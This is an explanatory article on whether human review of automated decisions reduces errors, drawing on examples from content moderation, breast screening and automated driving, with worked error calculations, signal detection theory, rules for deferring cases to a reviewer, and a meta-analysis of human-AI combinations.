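# Human review of automated decisions: does it reduce errors, and what goes wrong between reviewer and machine

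## What human review of automated decisions involves

Human review of automated decisions is any arrangement in which a person can confirm, change or stop a decision that a machine has made or proposed. Social media companies use it when software looks for posts that break their rules, breast screening programmes use it when software reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and car companies use it when software does some or all of the driving. The reviewer may be a moderator, a radiologist, a driver who supervises the car, a safety driver paid to sit in a test car, or a remote assistant. The fair way to judge the combination of person and machine is by the final decision it produces.

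The usual reason for adding a reviewer is to catch the machine's mistakes, but reviewers also make mistakes, and sometimes they overturn a decision the machine got right. Whether review reduces errors overall probably depends a good deal on practical details, such as how many seconds the reviewer has and whether the reviewer's decision is final.

### A flagged post

Suppose somebody posts a joke that contains an ethnic slur. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, describes the usual sequence. Software first compares the post with databases of known rule-breaking material and blocks it if it matches. Otherwise the post goes live, and a classifier, a program trained on earlier human rulings, estimates how likely it is to break a rule. If the estimate is above a high threshold, the platform may delete the post within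 seconds, with no person involved. Below that threshold, the post waits for a moderator and often stays visible, though perhaps to fewer people.

On Facebook and Instagram, one model makes the prediction and a separate system decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Most removals are automatic, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023). A rule under which the machine decides some cases alone and passes the rest to a person is called a deferral rule. Its weakness is that if the classifier does not flag a post and no user reports it, no moderator sees it.

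The moderator who does get the post has very little time to review it. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be*. The moderators described reviewing around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). Sixteen people cannot represent a whole industry, but a quota of that size leaves about 19 seconds per item even without breaks.

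According to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024), the post alone is sometimes enough for a moderator to decide, and in other cases moderators get extra context, for instance on a slur that some people have reclaimed. Hard cases can go to specialists. Meta orders the queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Within the rules, the moderator can remove a post or leave it up, but the layout of the tool can also influence that choice. On some of the platforms in the Indian interviews, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, which gives a hurried moderator a reason to remove it.

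A platform could instead have a person approve every post before publication. Ofcom calls this rare and names the adult site Pornhub and the children's app Lego Life as services that do it. Appeals are much more common. The author of a deleted post asks for another review and can usually add an explanation. A moderator then upholds the deletion or restores the post. This moderator may know more than the first one did, but comes to the case late and sees only contested decisions. As platforms automate more of the first decisions, the appeal may be the only point at which a person looks at the case (some laws require one). According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

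### A scored mammogram

Breast screening used double reading long before it used AI. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) defines double reading as two trained readers examining each mammogram, generally independently. Recalling every woman whom either reader marked would send many more healthy women for further tests, so most disagreements go to arbitration, in which the two readers discuss the case until they agree or a third person reads it. England's national guidance, *Breast screening* (2024), makes double reading mandatory but lets each local service choose between a panel and a third reader, and decide whether arbitrators also review women whom both readers marked. Hiding the first reader's opinion from the second is optional, and paperwork can reveal it anyway. Arbitrators see only cases that at least one reader has marked,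 so they can prevent recalls of healthy women but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed.

Software can take the second reader's place. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system from Google, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper. One model rates the examination as a whole from the four standard images. Another draws boxes around suspicious areas, and a third scores each box. The highest box score becomes the woman's score, and the software recommends recall if it is above a set threshold. At one of the two London centres in the study, a case went to a pair of arbitrators if the software and the first human reader disagreed. At the other, a case went to arbitration if either of them flagged it.

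The arbitrators saw the current images, any from the previous screening round, the first reader's notes and the software's boxes. They did not see the scores, so they knew where the software had marked something but not how highly it had rated the finding. They could also check whether a shadow had changed since the last visit, which the software could not do because it did not analyse earlier images. Their decision settled the case. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that in Norway one reading took a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41, while consensus or arbitration took about two minutes.

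Other designs show the radiologist the software's marks from the start, and the radiologist approves or rejects each one. This gives the radiologist authority over every case but reduces their independence somewhat, since a reader who has seen a mark may find it hard to assess the mammogram as if the mark weren't there. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. Software can also sort the cases so that low-risk mammograms get fewer human readings and high-risk ones get more.

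### A blocked lane

Whether the driver or the car handles a lane closed by cones depends on the level of automation in use. The industry uses a scale from the engineering body SAE, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels. A Level 0 system only warns the driver or helps for a moment. A Level 1 system steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system, known as partial automation, does both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) says the person is still driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". From Level 3 upwards, the system drives. At Level 3, the person must take over driving when the system requests it, according to SAE's chart (2022). This handover is called a takeover. Levels 4 and 5 never require one, but Level 4 works only under limited conditions.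 The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. It also describes the role the design gives the person, so a driver who has stopped watching the road is still the driver.

At Level 2 driving automation, the driver gets no request to intervene. If there are cones in the road, the driver has to notice them, notice that the car is not reacting, and steer or brake before the car reaches them. The driver has more complete and immediate authority than any reviewer in content moderation or radiology, but may have only a second or two to use it, after a long stretch in which nothing needed doing.

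A driverless Level 4 car has no one to take over. It may instead send a question to a remote assistant, such as which lane the cones are meant to close. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the company's assistants can see live camera feeds and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and they can rewind. They can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The question can be very narrow. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, quotes one that an assistant answered with a single word: "is this a school bus with active signals?"

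In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless car advice or information while the car still does the driving. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's assistants do not monitor its cars continuously, and the driving system can reject their suggestions. About 70 assistants were on duty at any one time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. May Mobility's assistants suggest or approve driving choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. If one of Aurora's driverless trucks gets no answer from an assistant, it must carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Aurora, 2026). Tesla's remote staff can drive the car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). None of the seven companies that the senator's office questioned would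 disclose how often its assistants step in.

### Counting the errors

Accuracy in all three fields is calculated from the same four counts. In this invented example, software screens 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software flags | 80 (true positives) | 495 (false positives) | 575 |
| Software does not flag | 20 (false negatives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,425 |
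| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone, 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%. A false positive is a harmless case with a flag on it, and a false negative is a true case without one. Prevalence is how common true cases are to begin with, here 1%. (Platforms also use the word for a measure of how often users view rule-breaking posts, which is something else.)

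Because cancer is rare among the women in the table, only about one flag in seven is a real cancer, although the software sounds accurate. If prevalence were 10%, the same sensitivity and specificity would make nearly two flags in three real, so the reviewer's job changes with the population even when the software stays the same. Low prevalence also makes a single figure for "accuracy" close to useless, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right for about 99% of these women, more often than the software in the table, while finding no cancer.

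A reviewer then checks only the 575 flagged women. The reviewer correctly clears 400 of the 495 false positives but accepts the other 95. Accepting a machine's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. The reviewer also dismisses 10 of the 80 real cancers. Rejecting a machine's output when it is right is called wrongful override. The reviewer has helped if the 400 false positives removed outweigh the 10 additional missed cancers. Even a perfect reviewer would not catch the 20 cancers that the software never flagged.

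### Better than what?

In this example, the person and machine together miss 30 cancers and raise 95 false alarms. A study can compare this result with the person alone, the machine alone, or whichever of the two does better.

Suppose the same reviewer, reading all 10,000 mammograms without software, would miss 35 cancers and raise 198 false alarms. The combination misses 30 cancers, fewer than the reviewer alone but more than the machine alone, which misses 20, so it fails the strictest comparison, which is with the better of the two. From the same data, one team could truthfully report that AI helps radiologists find more cancers, and another that adding a radiologist makes the AI's results worse. The combination also raises fewer false alarms than either alone. Adding the two kinds of error together would identify a single best option, but it would treat a missed cancer as no worse than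 a needless recall, which hardly anyone believes.

Which comparison matters depends on the decision being made. A hospital that has only radiologists needs to know whether software would improve on their results. A platform that already deletes posts automatically and is considering hiring moderators needs to compare the combination with the machine alone. Comparing the combination with whichever of the two performs better alone shows whether pairing them is worthwhile at all, but a combination can look better than the person for years without anyone making that comparison. Sometimes the comparison can't be made, because testing a Level 2 car alone, for example, would mean letting it drive in traffic with an inattentive driver.

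### Who decides what the right answer was

All of these counts require knowing the correct answer in each case. In breast screening, further tests show whether the women recalled by the programme have cancer. For the rest it takes longer to find out, and some will have an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result. Warren and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if pathology confirmed it within 39 months of the mammogram, which includes cancers found at the next three-yearly screen. They counted a woman as healthy only if she had a normal result and, unless she was 68 or over, a normal follow-up mammogram.

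This is about the strongest evidence in any of the three fields, but it has weaknesses. Longer follow-up adds cancers that no reader marked at the time, some of which may not have been visible yet, and this lowers the measured sensitivity of both people and software. Raw sensitivities from studies with different follow-up periods are therefore not comparable. Old records also favour the original human readers, because their recalls led to the tests that confirmed the cancers. A cancer that only the software would have caught enters the record later, if at all.

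Driving has no test like a biopsy to show whether a decision was right. Researchers mostly count crashes, which are rare and don't show which decision was at fault. Crash counts also leave out many bad decisions. For example, a car that passes a school bus with its stop arms out breaks Texas law even if it hits nobody. Interventions are even harder to judge. Once a driver has taken the wheel, nobody can observe what the car would have done, so a necessary intervention and a mistaken one may look the same in the log.

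The standard for judging a moderation decision is usually another moderator's opinion. Platforms have policies and detailed internal guidelines, but someone still has to decide whether a particular slur in a particular joke breaks them. In *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, Frederickson distinguishes checking an output against a fixed target from choosing the target. He is writing about medical evidence reviews, but much of moderation also seems to involve choosing the target. The reversal rate, the share of challenged decisions that reviewers overturn on appeal, depends on reviewers' opinions too, and it omits every mistake that nobody challenged. When Meta tests a new AI system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If the system interprets a joke correctly and the expert doesn't, that comparison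 alone would count the system's decision as an error.

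## Theory of when a reviewer removes errors

### The break-even condition

Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer looks at every decision. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of the machine's errors, but also wrongly overturns a share *w* of the decisions the machine got right. The share of wrong decisions after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first term counts the errors the reviewer let through, and the second counts the errors the reviewer added. Review lowers the total only if it removes more than it adds:

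*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 machine decisions, correcting 60% of the wrong ones (*c* = 60%) and spoiling 1% of the right ones (*w* = 1%). If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, it makes 200 errors. The reviewer corrects 120 of them and spoils 98 of the 9,800 right decisions, which leaves 178 errors. If the machine is wrong only 0.5% of the time, it makes 50 errors. The same reviewer corrects 30 of them and spoils about 100 right decisions, which raises the total from 50 to about 120. Review adds errors in the second case because the reviewer has far fewer errors to correct but still spoils about as many right decisions.

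The break-even error rate is *w*/(*c* + *w*), which here is 0.01/0.61, or about 1.6%. If the machine's error rate is lower than that, this reviewer adds more errors than they remove. Halving *w* would lower the break-even rate about as much as doubling *c*, but *c* is already 60% and can't exceed 100%.

The *e* in this condition is the machine's error rate among the cases the reviewer sees. In the invented screening example above, the reviewer saw only the 575 flagged women, of whom 495 were healthy, so the machine was wrong in 86% of the reviewed cases. At that rate, even a reviewer who dismisses one real cancer in eight easily reduces total errors. Since the reviewer's decision is final, the condition simplifies to the reviewer being more accurate than the machine on the reviewed cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI,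 used this form to predict a break-even reviewer accuracy of 93.05%. The measured break-even point was between 90% and 95%.

These calculations treat every error as equally bad. If each machine error instead does *K* times as much harm as each wrongful override, review reduces total harm when *e* × *c* × *K* > (1 − *e*) × *w*. With a machine error rate of 0.5%, the reviewer who corrected 30 errors and added about 100 reduces total harm if *K* is above 3.3, which is plausible if the machine's errors are mostly missed cancers and the reviewer's are mostly needless recalls. With a machine error rate of 2%, the reviewer corrected 120 errors and added 98, so review does net harm if an added error is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a corrected one. In the screening example, the reviewer prevented 40 needless recalls for each additional missed cancer, so review helped only if a missed cancer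 is less than 40 times as bad as a needless recall, and people who accept all the counts could still disagree about that.

Reviewing also takes time and money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) states that, for software that reads fields from financial documents, review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. With a machine error rate of 2%, the reviewer above removes a net 22 errors in 10,000 reviews, or one per 455, so an error would have to cost at least 455 times as much as a review for review to be worthwhile.

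### The link between catching and spoiling

A high catch rate means little without the rate of wrongful override beside it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker who rejected everything would catch every error. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports a less extreme case in which language models reviewed other models' answers. A model reviewing its own work caught the largest share of errors but produced no significant gain in accuracy, because it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but produced a significant gain. The self-reviewer's wrongful rejections did less damage than they could have, because in 15 of 18 cases the model being corrected gave the same correct answer again.

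Signal detection theory is the usual way to describe this trade-off. In each case, the reviewer forms an impression of how wrong the machine's decision looks. Errors look more wrong on average than right decisions do, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is *d*′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the reviewer can tell errors from right decisions. The reviewer's criterion is the point at which a decision looks wrong enough to overturn. A stricter criterion lowers both *w* and *c*.

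If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, *c* = 60% and *w* = 1% correspond to a *d*′ of about 2.6. With the same *d*′ and a stricter criterion for overturning the machine, the reviewer could have *c* = 30% and *w* = 0.1%. When the machine errs 0.5% of the time, this stricter reviewer cuts the errors from 50 to about 45, whereas the original reviewer raised them to 120. So a reviewer of a very good machine should rarely overturn it, and a low catch rate does not by itself indicate carelessness.

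*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) extends the theory to a person who receives alerts and knows how reliable they are. Such a person should use two criteria, accepting weaker evidence of a target after an alert and demanding stronger evidence without one. This is sensible on average, but it makes the person more likely to miss the targets that the machine missed.

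### When person and machine fail on the same cases

The catch rate depends heavily on whether the person and the machine are wrong on the same cases. Suppose each, working alone, is wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases, and the person judges 90% of the machine's errors correctly. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 3.7% of cases, and the person judges only 63% of the machine's errors correctly. If they are wrong on exactly the same cases, the person catches none of the machine's errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the general limits on how often two judges are both wrong. That rate can't exceed the lower of their individual error rates, and it can't fall below the product of those rates unless their errors are negatively correlated.

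A correlation of 0.3 between human and machine errors is plausible. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models judged whether images offered as legal evidence were synthetic. Across 999 images, the correlation between people's accuracy and a model's was 0.26 to 0.34, depending on the model. Between one model and another it was 0.66 to 0.84. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on visual questions, while the order was reversed for the models. The people and the models answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

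When the machine is a language model, the evidence on correlated errors favours a human second judge over another model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three language models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models' errors were more alike, so using more accurate models may make this problem worse. Adding many similar models doesn't solve it either. When 15 models answered questions on Colombian law for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

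### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage-screening task that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards. The effect seems to apply to each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

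For a reviewer, the machine's errors are the rare targets. Improving the machine therefore weakens the case for review in two ways, since there are fewer errors to catch and the reviewer probably catches a smaller share of them. If *c* falls from 60% to 30% and *w* stays at 1%, the break-even error rate rises from 1.6% to 3.2%, and reviewing the machine with a 2% error rate now increases the number of errors from 200 to 238.

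Whether *w* stays the same depends on what causes the prevalence effect. On the older explanation, searchers adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare. That would lower *w* too, as with the reluctant reviewer above, and review could still be worthwhile. If searchers have stopped paying attention, *w* does not fall to compensate. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets and raised more false alarms, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect.

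That is bad news for reviewers, but one experiment shouldn't settle it. The experimenters could vary how often the T appeared but not whose mind wandered, and they relied on people's own reports of mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect, because several of their statistical models fitted almost equally well. They also suspect that their questions kept people more alert than usual, in which case the experiment understates the role of mind wandering.

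Most remedies have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven, including pairs of searchers and enforced slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, raised detection. They also raised false alarms, as a looser criterion would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting artificial targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

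### When the watch is long

The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection as a watch goes on. Research on it began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators missed German submarines more often the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

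Psychologists still disagree about what declines during a long watch. Reviews in the 1970s mostly concluded that watchers adopt a stricter criterion over time. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found that in most conditions watchers also became worse at telling signals from non-signals. Critics replied that watchers in modern, easy tasks raise almost no false alarms from the start, so the rate can't fall much further and a stricter criterion can look like a loss of *d*′. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but reject the conclusion that watchers never lose the ability to discriminate. A third possibility is that watchers stop looking for a while. As with rare targets, the difference matters to a reviewer because a stricter criterion at least reduces wrongful overrides.

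The decline doesn't always occur. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, performance declined from the first signal onwards. Mackworth's situation is fairly close to that of a driver supervising partial automation on an empty motorway, but not to that of a moderator who must rule on a new post every 15 to 20 seconds. If the moderator gets worse during a shift, the cause may be something else.

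### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known argument that these problems are built into automation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The paper is about operators in factories and power plants, with examples from aircraft. Her argument has roughly six premises.

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over if it fails. This is an empirical claim about how engineers work, and it could be false of a particular system.
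2. Manual skills fade without practice. This is empirical too, but the evidence she cites is indirect. It shows that experienced operators adjust a process smoothly while inexperienced ones overshoot, and it doesn't follow anyone's skill as it fades.
3. Good decisions depend on knowledge that operators keep through use, and on a picture of the current situation that takes time to build. Her evidence for the second part is an observation: operators of manual plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process is doing.
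4. Nobody can watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. For this she cites Mackworth. It is the premise with the most experiments behind it, though "impossible", her word, is a strong description of a 10% decline.
5. If the machine decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. This is mostly a matter of logic, given the "if".
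6. An operator usually has to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, so the takeover demands more skill than normal running does. This is partly true by definition, but how unusual the failures are is an empirical question.

A more reliable machine therefore leaves the person less prepared for when it fails. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) restates the irony for AI, noting that designers build a system to improve on human judgement and then appoint humans to oversee it. It also cites cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and describes the overall evidence as mixed.

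The fifth premise seems the weakest as an argument against review in general. A reviewer who is far worse than the machine when working alone can still reduce its errors by overriding only the obvious ones. Reviewers may also have information the machine lacks, such as the earlier mammograms that the arbitrators in London could consult. Bainbridge says that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, so her argument applies most strongly to drivers. Radiologists and moderators decide cases all day, which keeps them in practice, at least until software takes over the routine cases.

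She therefore recommends using alarms to monitor the process, and shutting it down automatically if it can stop safely and cheaply. She also wants operators to control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommends training in general strategies. She thinks it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

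### Rules for joining two judgements

So far the reviewer has had the last word, but an organisation can also combine two judgements by a fixed rule. It can flag a case if either judge flags it, flag it only if both do, or let agreement stand and send disagreements to a third judge, as arbitration does in breast screening. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ be the judges' sensitivities and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ their specificities. If the judges' errors are independent, both among true cases and among harmless ones, the results are:

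| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Either flags | 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) | *p*₁*p*₂ |
| Both flag | *s*₁*s*₂ | 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) |
| Third judge | *s*₁*s*₂ + *s*₃[*s*₁(1 − *s*₂) + *s*₂(1 − *s*₁)] | *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₃[*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)] |

A reviewer who checks only the cases the machine flags applies the "both flag" rule, which is why sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% in the screening example.

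Assuming that judges err independently is rarely safe. Allowing for correlation adds a covariance term, *k*, to the chance that both judges flag a true case, which becomes *s*₁*s*₂ + *k*. For judges who tend to err together, *k* lies between zero and the smaller sensitivity minus *s*₁*s*₂, according to *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*. The same correction applies to the specificities. The next table gives results for judges who each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. In the last two columns, the first two judges' results have a correlation of 0.5, and the third judge remains independent of both.

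| Rule | Sensitivity, independent | Specificity, independent | Sensitivity, correlated | Specificity, correlated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Either flags | 96.0% | 90.3% | 88.0% | 92.6% |
| Both flag | 64.0% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 97.4% |
| Third judge | 89.6% | 99.3% | 84.8% | 97.1% |

When the judges' errors are correlated, the first two rules perform more like a single judge. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that the "either" rule loses sensitivity and gains specificity, while the "both" rule does the opposite. The third-judge rule loses on both measures, because when the first two judges make the same mistake they agree, and the case never reaches the third. The rule would do even worse if the third judge tended to make the same mistakes as the first two.

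*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives two limits that hold whatever the correlation. The "either" rule's false positive rate can't exceed the sum of the two judges' rates, here 10%, and the "both" rule's sensitivity can't fall below *s*₁ + *s*₂ − 1, here 60%. Practical arrangements affect the correlation. At the sites in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, the second reader could look at the first reader's opinion, which probably made their opinions more alike. Software that reads without seeing that opinion avoids this source of agreement. The third judge can also be wrong. Warren and colleagues found that arbitrators in London overruled some of the software's correct recalls.

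### Deciding which cases to pass on

If review helps only where the machine is wrong often enough, it makes sense to review only those cases. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and 60 of them fall among the 1,000 decisions with the lowest confidence scores. If the reviewer with *c* = 60% and *w* = 1% checks everything, the total rises to 139 errors. If the reviewer checks only the 1,000 low-confidence decisions, 24 of the 60 errors remain and the reviewer adds about 9. With the 40 unreviewed errors, the total is about 73.

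The oldest rule for choosing which cases to send to a reviewer comes from the engineer C. K. Chow, in 1970. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that a program which can decline to decide, at a fixed penalty, should do so whenever its expected loss from deciding is higher than that penalty. If the penalty for declining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the program should decide only when it is at least 90% sure.

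A fixed cost implies that the reviewer is equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced it with the reviewer's expected loss on each case and called the result learning to defer. They proved that a rule like Chow's is the special case in which the reviewer's loss never varies. In their example, a program is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. A fixed-cost rule passes these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should decide despite its low confidence. If the doctor is very good at some other condition, the program should pass those cases to the doctor even when its confidence is fairly high.

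*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the best possible rule when all errors count equally: the machine should hand a case to the expert if the expert is at least as likely to get it right. The machine should therefore keep a case if its chance of being right is 70% and the expert's is 60%, but hand it over if its chance is 95% and the expert's is 98%.

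One way to apply this rule is to train the machine as usual, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can go wrong when there are two groups of cases, the expert always gets the larger group right, and the machine is too simple to learn both. Trained alone, the machine does badly on both groups. It would be better to train it on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Their method therefore treats "defer" as one more answer the machine can give, and trains it to decide and to defer at the same time. This requires a sample of the expert's past decisions.

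All of these rules depend on the machine's estimate of its own chance of being right. If it assigns a 99% probability to a wrong answer, the case doesn't go to the reviewer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. Separate thresholds help if the machine is overconfident about one class, but they can't help much if it gives the same high score to right and wrong answers within a class.

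Suppose the machine's confidence in the example above is unrelated to its accuracy, so that only 10 of its 100 errors fall among the 1,000 decisions with the lowest confidence. The reviewer corrects 6 of them but makes about 10 correct decisions wrong, so the total rises to about 104 errors. Even a perfect reviewer could only reduce it to 90. The reviewer's corrections wouldn't reveal the problem, since they cover only the cases sent for review. Somebody has to check a sample of the high-confidence decisions to find the errors among them.

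## Experiments comparing people, machines and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 laboratory experiments that tested whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

### How the meta-analysis worked

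Vaccaro and colleagues searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, an experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the machine alone and the two together, with enough statistics to compare them. Of 5,126 papers, 74 contained qualifying experiments. Their 106 experiments yielded 370 comparisons, because many tested several arrangements or measured performance in more than one way. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so almost all of this evidence is about human review.

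Some experiments measured accuracy, and others measured error or quality. The meta-analysis converts these results to one scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the combination's average score minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points below the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

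The main analysis compares the combination with whichever of the person or the machine had the better average in that experiment. This slightly biases the comparison against the combination when the two are close, because the higher of two measured averages is more likely to have been raised by chance. A second analysis compares the combination with people alone. The statistical model treats comparisons from the same experiment as related, so an experiment with a dozen conditions doesn't count as a dozen experiments.

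### What the pooled experiments found

People and machines together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, with an average effect of −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Leaving out any one paper or experiment kept the average between −0.28 and −0.19. But individual results varied greatly, and sampling error explains almost none of that variation. The combination beat the better of the two in 140 of the 315 comparisons of accuracy on decision tasks.

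| Comparisons | Number | Against the better of the two | Against people alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | +0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) |
| Machine better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | +0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | +0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |

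Participants in a decision task choose among set options or give a number, while those in a creation task produce something open-ended, such as a text. The gain on creation tasks could be zero, since there were only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Judging a post or a mammogram is a decision task, so the less encouraging result applies.

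The split by who was stronger is much larger. When people were better than the machine, adding the machine improved on both. When the machine was better, adding a person made its results worse. (In the last row the baseline is people alone in both columns. The two figures differ only because they come from different statistical models, and a model fitted to those 121 comparisons alone gives 0.39 for both.)

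Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), in which participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, which is barely better than chance. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, and people who saw its answers were right 69% of the time. The combination therefore made 31 errors per 100 reviews, compared with the AI's 27. It fell short of the break-even condition because people spoiled four more right answers per 100 reviews than they corrected wrong ones. If they corrected nine of the AI's 27 errors, for example, they must also have spoiled 13 of its 73 right answers.

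The same experimenters also had people identify birds, again with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI were right 90%. Together they made 10 errors in 100, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63%. The AI was a simulation with the same fixed accuracy for birds and hotel reviews, so the difference between the two experiments was how much the people knew.

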